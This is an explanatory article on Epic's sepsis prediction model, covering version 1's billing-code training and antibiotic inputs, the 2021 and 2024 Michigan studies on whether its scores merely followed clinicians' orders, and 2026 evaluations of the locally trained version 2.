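# Epic's sepsis prediction model: the 2022 revision and the 2024 test of whether it followed clinicians' suspicions

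## What was Epic's first sepsis model, and why was it in question by 2021?

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates, several times an hour, how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, the largest US seller of electronic health records, builds the model into its records software. It can alert staff when a patient's estimated risk passes a level the hospital has chosen.

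Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model applied the same fixed formula at every hospital. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, a 2024 study in NEJM AI by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, examined only version 1, using records from 2018 to 2020, though it is often cited against "the Epic model" in general. Doubts about version 1 were already public in 2021, and most of them concern how to decide when sepsis begins.

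### Sepsis and the trouble with dating it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to at least 1.7 million adult hospitalizations a year in the United States, according to *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. The case for a warning system is that patients die less often when they promptly get antibiotics and intravenous fluids, the main early treatments.

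The early signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast heartbeat and an abnormal white cell count, also occur in other conditions, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) describes sepsis as a syndrome with no gold-standard test, in which organ damage can stay hidden and an unexplained failing organ may be the only clue to an infection. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan physician who studied Epic's model, said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that sepsis is certain after the fact but often unclear "when it's unfolding".

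Anyone testing a warning against past cases therefore needs a rule for working out from the record when sepsis began. Three rules recur in the studies of Epic's model.

Sepsis-3, Singer and colleagues' definition, requires an infection plus a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4 on measurements such as blood oxygen, platelets and creatinine. The infection criterion depended on clinicians' decisions when the task force tested it on hospital records, because infection counted as "suspected" only if staff had both sent a body fluid for culture and given antibiotics. Some SOFA points also depend on treatments, such as drugs that raise blood pressure.

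Medicare judges hospitals' sepsis care by a measure called SEP-1. According to the Quality Reporting Center, its clinical criteria for severe sepsis are a documented infection, one sign of organ dysfunction, and at least two signs of systemic inflammation (the "SIRS" criteria: abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing or white cell count). A clinician's written diagnosis of severe sepsis can replace all three criteria. A note in the chart that infection is suspected meets the infection criterion, with no culture or antibiotic required.

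The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event is the definition that depends most on what staff do. It requires organ dysfunction, a blood culture and several consecutive days of antibiotics, and the CDC's reporting rules date the event by the culture or the first antibiotic day, whichever came earlier. The CDC based the definition on clinical data because hospitals' billing codes had given a misleading picture of sepsis trends. Between 2009 and 2014, the codes showed sepsis becoming more common and less deadly, while clinical data showed no change in either. CDC (2018) attributes the difference to growing awareness, coding bias and financial incentives.

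Under all three rules, a patient whom nobody suspects of infection generally does not count as a sepsis case, so finding such a patient does not improve a model's measured performance. The rules also distinguish clinician recognition from sepsis onset. Clinician recognition is when staff begin to act on possible sepsis. Researchers approximate it by the first order for a culture, antibiotics, sometimes fluids, or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. Sepsis onset is when the patient first meets the full formal definition. Recognition often comes first because doctors start treatment before the patient meets every criterion, and SEP-1 rewards them for doing so.

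### How version 1 worked

Epic developed version 1 on about 405,000 patient encounters, a figure that Jercich gives in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, from three health organizations that it has not named. The model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input x by a fixed weight b, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

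score = 100 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ))

"Penalized" means that the fitting method keeps the weights small so that the formula does not reflect chance patterns in the training data. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a score of 6, taken literally, means an estimated 6% risk of sepsis.

Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company had tried hundreds of variables and kept about 50. They included vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past hospital visits and medication orders, including those for antibiotics. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic recommended setting the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan's operations committee chose 6.

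To train the model, Epic used billing codes to label past cases as sepsis or not, and set the time of onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Every hospital has these data, but billing practice varies between hospitals and between departments. Andrew Wong, a Michigan physician, told MedCity News for *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) that the model had in effect learned who would be billed for sepsis. Singh objected to the timing, because Epic had built a model of sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians", and clinicians miss cases.

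The timing matters even more because the model uses antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2:00 and orders a culture and antibiotics. At 2:15 the software recalculates, and the antibiotic order raises the patient's score past the alert level. At 3:00 a laboratory result comes back and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model is credited with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert. This is label leakage, a model's use of inputs that already reveal the answer it is meant to predict. It can inflate a model's measured accuracy without helping anyone. It can also happen unintentionally, since University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) notes that patients do not get blood cultures and antibiotics until symptoms have appeared.

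An antibiotic order doesn't always mean that a clinician already suspects sepsis. A patient on antibiotics for pneumonia is at higher risk of sepsis than one recovering from a knee operation, and a model could legitimately use that fact. A list of inputs can't show how much of a model's accuracy comes from such differences in risk and how much comes from clinicians' suspicions, so the model has to be tested.

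### Three ways to score a warning

In a hypothetical group of ten patients, the three who go on to develop sepsis have scores of 9, 7 and 3, and the other seven have scores of 8, 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1.

With the alert threshold set at 6, the model flags four patients (those scoring 9, 8, 7 and 6), and two of them develop sepsis. Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, is two out of three, or 67%. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who develop sepsis, is two out of four, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all three cases but flags seven patients, so the positive predictive value falls to 43%.

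AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it doesn't depend on the alert level. Three patients with sepsis and seven without make 21 pairs. The patient with sepsis at 9 has a higher score than all seven without it, the one at 7 has a higher score than six, and the one at 3 has a higher score than three, so the AUROC is 16 out of 21, or 0.76. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. When the Michigan results came out, Tech Brew (2021) and other outlets wrongly took an AUROC of 0.63 to mean that the model was "correct 63% of the time".

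### The 2021 validation

Those results appeared in JAMA Internal Medicine in June 2021. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They replaced Epic's labels with a composite definition, under which a patient had sepsis if they met either the CDC's criteria or a version of Medicare's, which required a diagnosis code accompanied by two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By that standard, 2,552 hospitalizations (7%) involved sepsis.

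Epic's documentation gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At Michigan's alert level of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was only modestly better than chance. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. If they rechecked patients at every alert to catch sepsis due within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

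Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. The first wave of Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients by then, which may account for much of the excess.

Epic responded that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while attending physicians and nurses would want a higher one. It added that the model would likely have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

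The threshold argument partly answers the complaint about false alarms, but it doesn't answer the one about the AUROC, which is the same at every threshold. Raising the threshold would also have made the model miss more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. Michigan's own committee had chosen the threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The 183 sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics are better evidence for Epic, because an alert might have helped them. They made up 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model flagged 38 hospitalizations for each one of them.

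Singh did not think that Epic had miscalculated. The two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and an earlier evaluation suggests how much that can matter. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), one of whose authors worked for Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals, using billing codes to identify sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.73, close to Epic's range and well above the 0.62 of the hospitals' existing warning score. Sepsis occurred in 18% of the Colorado hospitalizations, compared with 7% in Michigan. The patients also differed, so the definition of sepsis can't explain the whole gap between the Colorado and Michigan results.

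The Colorado study also found that the model reached a score of 5 a median of seven hours after staff had drawn the first lactate sample. Part of the delay was unrelated to the formula, because the software did not run in the emergency departments, where many of these patients first came under suspicion. Still, it is hard to call a warning early when it arrives hours after staff have begun testing for sepsis. In June 2021, Singh told the health news outlet STAT, in a remark that Tech Brew passed on, that the model was predicting what physicians were already doing. In September, STAT's Casey Ross wrote about the model's inputs, particularly antibiotic orders, as a possible reason for its poor performance in real hospitals.

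By then, Epic could cite new evidence for its model. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, a trial randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care in which staff could see the model's warning. According to Barey, patients in the second group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner, and MetroHealth reported that they spent more days alive and out of hospital on average. A randomized trial is stronger evidence of benefit than any AUROC. But MetroHealth tested the warning together with a team of pharmacists and physicians who responded to it. The trial is also compatible with Singh's remark, because a prompt can speed up treatment for a patient whom staff already half suspect of having sepsis.

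The Michigan validation could not test that remark directly. Wong and colleagues used each patient's scores up to the onset of sepsis, and many doctors had already ordered cultures or antibiotics by then. The AUC of 0.63 therefore includes any improvement the model got from those orders.

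## What did the 2024 study find, and does it show that the model followed clinicians?

Kamran, Singh and colleagues tested Singh's remark by discarding every score the software produced after staff began to act. They used records of adult inpatient stays between October 2018 and December 2020 at Michigan Medicine, the same hospital as in the 2021 validation, outside the psychiatric and rehabilitation units. They excluded patients who arrived with sepsis and patients whom staff had started treating before anyone measured vital signs, since no warning could have come first. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of the remaining 77,582 stays (4.9%), under a composite of CDC and Medicare criteria similar to the one used in 2021.

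### The same scores with three cut-offs

An order for a lactate test, a blood culture, antibiotics or intravenous fluids counted as a sign that staff had begun to act. In 3,193 of the sepsis stays (84.8%), at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The lactate test most often came first. The median lead time was 43 to 55 minutes for lactate tests, cultures and antibiotics, but a quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours ahead. In the remaining 573 sepsis stays, the patient met the criteria before staff had placed any of these orders. Alerts were most likely to give staff new information in those stays.

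Kamran and colleagues represented each stay by the highest score the model had produced before a chosen cut-off time. They reasoned that an alert goes off the first time a score passes the threshold, so the highest score determines whether staff get an alert.

Suppose a patient scores 2 and then 4, and a doctor orders a lactate test. The score then rises to 7, the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and the score peaks at 20 before the patient recovers and goes home. The highest score is 20 over the whole stay, 7 before the patient meets the sepsis criteria, and 4 before the lactate order. At Michigan's alert level of 6, the model catches this patient if scores count over the whole stay or until the patient meets the sepsis criteria, but not if they count only until the lactate order.

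The table gives the results for all 77,582 stays. The last two columns show the percentages as approximate counts per 1,000 stays, of which about 49 would involve sepsis.

| Scores counted up to | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Stays flagged per 1,000 | Sepsis cases caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | about 240 | about 38 |
| Sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | about 230 | about 18 |
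| First order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | about 195 | about 10 |

The counts of flagged stays are rough because Kamran and colleagues rounded the positive predictive values. A reported 5%, for example, could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, or between 175 and 215 flagged stays. Allowing for this rounding, the number of flagged stays hardly changes from one cut-off to the next, while the number of sepsis cases among them falls from 38 to 10.

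The discharge figures look good because they include scores from after patients already had sepsis. Kamran and colleagues calculated them only as an upper bound and wrote that "none of these predictions are clinically meaningful". The figure of 0.62 is close to the 0.63 from the 2021 validation. The new result was for scores from before the first order, when staff had not yet acted. The model flagged about a fifth of all stays at that point and caught a fifth of the sepsis cases, as it would have done by picking patients at random. One in 20 flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, the same rate as among all inpatients.

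### The press version

Most readers saw these results reported as percentages. The University of Michigan Engineering press release said the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time", but only 62% before patients met the sepsis criteria and 53% before a blood culture order. Becker's Hospital Review called the three numbers the model's "accuracy". Kennedy, in *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility*, correctly reported AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.47, but then wrote that the tool had "correctly flagged high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases".

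All three percentages are AUROCs, which the press release described correctly a few lines earlier. The shares of sepsis patients the model flagged were 79%, 38% and 20%. The 53% also comes from a different analysis, which counted scores up to the blood culture order even if staff had already ordered a lactate test or antibiotics. With all four kinds of order included, the AUROC was 0.47.

Both mistakes made the model look better than it was. A reader of the news coverage would think that the model found about half of sepsis patients before doctors acted, but it found a fifth. The press release's comparison with a coin toss was fair.

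### Which orders made the difference

Kamran and colleagues also applied the cut-off to one kind of order at a time. The AUROC fell most, to 0.53, when they counted only scores up to the blood culture order, and barely changed, to 0.61, with the fluids order as the cut-off. The AUROCs for lactate tests and antibiotics were in between. When the researchers grouped the orders, the AUROC was 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (lactate or culture) and 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids).

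The researchers took the larger drop for diagnostic orders as a sign that the model benefited from "human clinical intuition", since doctors tend to order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The timing of the orders complicates that interpretation. Fluids were part of only 29% of sepsis stays, and the median fluids order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so a cut-off at the fluids order removes few scores. Diagnostic orders tend to come earlier than treatment orders, as the researchers acknowledge, and an earlier cut-off makes prediction harder for any model.

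The AUROC of 0.55 is also evidence about antibiotics, the input that critics had singled out in 2021. Before the first treatment order, no antibiotic order can have raised the patient's score. If the antibiotic input were the whole explanation, removing its influence should have lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to about 0.47. It fell to 0.55, roughly half as far, and some of that fall must be due to the earlier cut-off. So if the model was following clinicians, it was probably picking up more than their antibiotic orders. It may have been using laboratory results, because staff order more tests on patients who worry them.

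### Less data and unequal stays

The AUROC fell by 0.15 when Kamran and colleagues moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order. Label leakage would produce such a fall, but an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. At the time of the first order, the median sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 on meeting the sepsis criteria. Even a model that relied only on the patient's physical condition would do worse with less data.

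To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues divided the sepsis stays into five groups by how many orders were on record when staff first acted. For each group, they calculated the AUROC before staff first acted and again before the patient met the sepsis criteria, using all the patients without sepsis for comparison. The model did worse before staff acted in every group, so a shortage of data can't easily explain the whole drop. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that the shortage explains some of the drop. The analysis also doesn't hold the amount of data constant, because a patient with 90 orders on record when staff first act will have more by the time the criteria are met, and the later score uses them all.

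Differences in length of stay also distort a comparison of highest scores, because a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high score. Half of the Michigan sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while the median patient without sepsis went home after 86 hours. At one score every 20 minutes, the model would produce 15 scores in 5 hours and 258 in 86 hours.

If the scores were pure noise, each of those 273 numbers would be equally likely to be the highest. The sepsis patient would have the highest score only 15 times in 273, giving an AUROC of about 0.05 instead of 0.5. Real scores for one patient change slowly between readings, so the true effect is far smaller, but it still lowers the AUROC. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, which is otherwise odd for a model that merely lacks information. The bias is reversed for the discharge figure.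 Sepsis patients stayed a median of 268 hours in all, which gave them more chances of a high score, so the AUROC of 0.87 is probably too high.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, measured this effect in intensive care patients, using their own models. They paired each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen sepsis patient, and ignored the first patient's scores after the hour at which the second developed sepsis. This matching raised the AUROC for highest scores by 0.04 on American records and by 0.08 on records from Berlin. They consider it "strictly necessary" for this kind of scoring. Adding these increases to the Michigan result would give an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.55. This is only a rough guide, and the correction could well be larger in Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed two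 to four times as long as those in the intensive care records.

The size of the problem depends on how Kamran and colleagues handled the scores of patients without sepsis, many of whom also get antibiotics, fluids or a lactate test. If the authors stopped counting those patients' scores at the first such order, the stays with and without sepsis would be closer in length. They do not say in the article's main text whether they did this, but their results suggest that they did not. Subtracting the sepsis cases from the flagged stays leaves about 200 false alarms per 1,000 stays at all three cut-offs, allowing for rounding. Leaving out later scores for patients without sepsis should have removed some of those false alarms.

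### A model that saw no orders

The best evidence on leakage comes from a second model, which Kamran and colleagues built for comparison. It was also a penalized logistic regression, but it used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits, not clinicians' orders. Less data and unequal stays should affect this model too, so any additional fall in the performance of Epic's model needs another explanation.

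| | Before sepsis criteria | Before first order | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's version 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The comparison model's AUROC fell by 0.09, even though it did not use orders as inputs. By this crude estimate, about three-fifths of the fall in Epic's model would have happened without leakage, and the other 0.06 suggests leakage. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since the margin of error on each AUROC was about 0.01.

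However, Epic's model also uses laboratory results, which are legitimate evidence of a patient's condition but take longer to arrive than vital signs, which are available almost from the start. An early cut-off will therefore lower the performance of a model that depends on blood tests more than one that depends on pulse and temperature, even if neither relies on clinicians' suspicions. The 0.06 could also be an underestimate, because nursing scores can include a nurse's judgment that a patient looks unwell, in which case the comparison model had some leakage too.

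Recalculating version 1's scores for the same stays with the medication orders blanked out would have been a cleaner test, but Kamran and colleagues used the scores that Epic's software had already produced. They wrote that the fall was likely due to both reliance on treatment indicators and the limited data available early in a stay. The university was less cautious in its press release headline, writing that the tool "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions".

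### Epic's response

Epic did not dispute the numbers in its reply. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows. The spokesperson said these organizations had published evidence of 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and of antibiotics arriving about 40 minutes sooner, without greater use of antibiotics.

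Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model could identify future sepsis patients before staff acted, while Epic's evidence concerns what happened to patients once hospitals had built a response around the alerts. Both sets of findings could be right, as with the MetroHealth trial. The evidence on treatment times is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics when an emergency department used the model.

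Epic's spokesperson described the model in the study as the one those organizations had used, and the February coverage in Becker's did not mention a newer version. A later Becker's Hospital Review item, *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, reported that the Michigan researchers had tested the older version.

### No early warning, and why

The evidence that the model gave no early warning is much stronger than the evidence that this was because it was copying clinicians, though people often take the study to have shown both.

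At Michigan between 2018 and 2020, version 1 gave staff no useful early warning of sepsis. A fairer comparison of stays might well raise the AUROC above 0.5, but it would not change how many false alarms staff received over patients' full stays. For each sepsis patient the model flagged before the first order, it flagged about 19 patients who never developed sepsis.

A more serious objection is that the first order may have had another purpose, such as treating pneumonia. In that case, a warning that came after the order but before anyone suspected sepsis should have counted in the model's favor, but didn't. Even if none of the early orders were related to sepsis, the right figures would be those for the sepsis criteria, and these are also poor, with a sensitivity of 38% and a positive predictive value of 8%.

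The study also covered only one hospital and used one composite definition of sepsis. For part of the study period, the scores could trigger live alerts, which might have changed what doctors ordered. Kamran and colleagues doubt that the alerts mattered, because their result for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria was similar to the result of the 2021 validation, which had excluded hospital stays eligible for alerts.

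Two other studies had similar results. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested version 1 on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. It alerted doctors a median of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis, and its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran versions 1 and 2 silently at four health systems. Version 1 again performed poorly before clinicians had recognized sepsis.

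The study partly supports the claim that version 1 tracked clinicians' suspicions. The claim is plausible given the model's inputs and how Epic trained it. The additional fall of 0.06 is about what such tracking would produce, but missing laboratory results could produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

Even if leakage accounts for all of the 0.06, it mainly explains why the model looked better than chance once doctors had begun to act, not why it was so weak before then. The comparison model, which did not use orders, reached only 0.51 before doctors acted. Removing orders from Epic's formula would have given a more accurate measure of its performance, but probably would not have produced an early warning.

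## What did Epic change in version 2, and does it warn before clinicians act?

Version 2 has a new formula and a new definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. In tests published in 2026, it ranked patients by sepsis risk much better than chance before staff placed their first order, which version 1 had failed to do at Michigan. But most of the patients in those tests were unlikely to have sepsis, which makes the model look better than it would on a hospital ward.

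Epic began developing version 2 in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan validation appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022, according to the company's statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives the release date as November. The two dates may refer to different stages of the rollout.

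### The new formula and the new label

Version 2 replaces version 1's weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110, and gives each final group a number. The training software builds one small tree, measures its errors, fits a second tree to those errors, and repeats the process many times. The total for a patient x is

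F(x) = f₀ + η·t₁(x) + η·t₂(x) + … + η·t_M(x)

where f₀ is a starting value, each t is the number from one tree, and η is a small constant that limits the influence of any single tree. In version 1, a fast heartbeat added the same amount to every patient's total. In version 2 it can count for more in a patient whose blood pressure is also low.

Epic chose 66 inputs for version 2 from 900 candidates, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Version 1 had about 50. The score still runs from 0 to 100 but is no longer a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Epic suggested that hospitals evaluating the model start with an alert threshold of 25.

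Epic also changed the training label in version 2, from billing codes to the Sepsis-3 definition. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. Singer and colleagues published the definition in 2016, and Wong and colleagues date the release of version 1 to 2018, so Epic must have settled the design well before the release. The new label is closer to a patient's physical condition than billing codes are, but it still includes only patients whom staff chose to culture and treat.

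### What became of the antibiotic inputs

Epic seems to have reduced the role of antibiotic orders, but there is no public evidence that it removed antibiotics from the model. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic was "reducing its reliance on clinician orders for antibiotics". Dutta and colleagues still list medication administration among the inputs but don't say which medications. Wong and colleagues count antibiotic inputs among the likely weaknesses of version 1 and write that version 2 "addressed prior methodological concerns", but they don't explain what Epic did about the antibiotic inputs.

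If Epic did switch from medication orders to administration, the change would help a little. A nurse gives an antibiotic some time after a doctor orders it, so the model would receive that information later, but it would still reflect what the doctor suspects. Other medications can be legitimate evidence. Chemotherapy, for example, raises a patient's risk of infection whether or not anyone suspects sepsis.

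Removing antibiotics from the inputs would not end label leakage. Version 2 also uses laboratory values and procedures, and it leaves most missing values blank instead of estimating them. Tree models that work this way can send patients with no result for a test down a separate branch. If lactate is one of the inputs, ordering the test could raise a patient's score even when the result is normal.

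### Local training

Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system with nine hospitals, trained version 2 before testing it. Epic determined the architecture, inputs and training settings. The health system's staff matched each input to the corresponding item in their records, then trained the model on about 250,000 adult visits from January to May 2023, using the Sepsis-3 definition to label cases. Dutta and colleagues tested the model on visits from March to August 2024, so the training and test visits did not overlap.

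Local training is meant to account for differences between hospitals' patients. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A high heart rate or low platelet count is a weaker sign of sepsis on a cancer ward, because many patients there have one for other reasons. A model trained on that hospital's records can give these signs less weight. Patrick Lyons, an intensive care physician who studies prediction models, told STAT (2022) that local training would probably improve accuracy even at hospitals with "vastly different case mixes".

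Training on local data can also teach a model how the local doctors behave. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a lactate test only when a patient worries them. Any lactate result there is strong evidence that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and a locally trained model could learn to rely on it. The model would score well on the hospital's past records but give the doctors little new information. It could also become less accurate if nurses later began drawing lactate from everyone with a fever. Neither of the large 2026 studies tested for this directly.

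It is also unclear how much of version 2's improvement comes from local training. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained the model locally, so the researchers could not evaluate it without local training. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local training at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, and got an AUROC of 0.86 when scoring each visit once. This is within the range for the locally trained model, which suggests that the new formula and label account for a good part of the gain.

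The four-system study found large differences in performance between the systems, even after each had trained the model on its own patients. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that local training was "designed to address the site-level variability" found in earlier research, and cited the same study as independent validation.

Many hospitals have not switched to version 2. In May 2025, Epic reported 125 health care organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1. Harris Health in Houston, whose emergency departments supplied the data for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, began using version 1 in December 2022, after Epic had released version 2.

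### Results at four health systems

Wong and colleagues analyzed 227,091 adult visits between 2023 and 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. They included both emergency department patients and admitted patients. Version 2 had just taken over the live alerts at all four systems, while version 1 ran in silent mode.

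The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and treated the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body fluid culture as the point when clinicians recognized it. They chose a threshold for each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases before onset, because the systems used different alert levels.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
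| AUROC before clinician recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Median warning before recognition, hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Counting only the scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis, instead of all scores before its onset, lowered version 2's AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The corresponding drop in the 2024 study of version 1 was 0.15. If version 2 depended heavily on orders for cultures, antibiotics or lactate, removing the scores that followed those orders should have lowered its AUROC more.

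The warning times cover only the patients the model caught, so they are less impressive than they look. They are also approximate, since Wong and colleagues give slightly different ranges in different parts of the article. The positive predictive values apply to scores up to sepsis onset, and the main results don't include a matching figure for scores before recognition.

At these rates, the model would flag about 190 patients per 1,000 visits at Michigan and catch 25 of 41 sepsis cases. At MetroHealth, it would flag about 50 per 1,000 and catch 11 of 18. The burden is heavier if staff respond to every high score, because they would have to respond to between 24 and 69 of them, depending on the system, to find one case of sepsis that begins within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

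On the same patients, version 1's AUROC before sepsis onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity ranged from 7% to 14%. Version 2 did better at every system and every threshold, and it also did better before clinicians recognized sepsis. Currey and Tarabichi had found a similar gap in 2025 in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Across 35,076 visits, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for version 1.

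The live alerts complicate the comparison at the four systems. Suppose version 2 flags a patient and a doctor responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics. Those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert counts as a correct prediction. Because the orders come after the alert, it also counts as a warning given before the doctor suspected sepsis. This scoring is right if the patient had sepsis, but wrong if the doctor was treating a false alarm. Version 1 ran silently, so its predictions could not prompt orders that improved its results.

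Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that the sepsis rate did not change after version 2 replaced version 1. They add that the systems were already using version 1 for alerts and changed nothing else about their response. This makes a large distortion less likely but doesn't rule one out, because the new alerts could have changed which patients met the definition without changing how many did.

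### A silent test and an odd result for lactate

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 visits. Its AUROC was 0.94 when sepsis was defined by criteria based on Medicare's SEP-1, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases a median of 3.4 hours ahead and flagged 21% of all visits. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

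The researchers then repeated the 2024 test without the scores from after staff had acted, which they marked by the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order. The AUROC did not fall for Sepsis-3 or the CDC definition, and fell slightly for SEP-1. They concluded that there was "no significant degradation" under any definition.

For Sepsis-3, that result follows partly from the definition. Dutta and colleagues dated sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics, so their original scores already stopped at about the time of the new cut-off. The CDC definition has much the same problem. The SEP-1 result is more informative because that definition dates sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, so the small fall there counts in the model's favor.

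However, when only scores from before the first lactate order were counted, version 2's AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, almost as large a drop as the one for version 1 in 2024. That drop is hard to reconcile with "no significant degradation". One explanation is that version 2 relies on lactate tests, which reflect doctors' suspicions.

But the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the positive predictive value over different levels of sensitivity, rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Random scoring would give a value equal to the share of patients with sepsis, so the measure tends to rise when sepsis is more common. Taking information away from a model should not improve it, so the most likely reason for the rise is that the lactate analysis covered a different and sicker group, perhaps only patients who had a lactate test. Sepsis would be more common among them, and the patients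 without sepsis would be harder to distinguish from those with it, which would lower the AUROC even without leakage.

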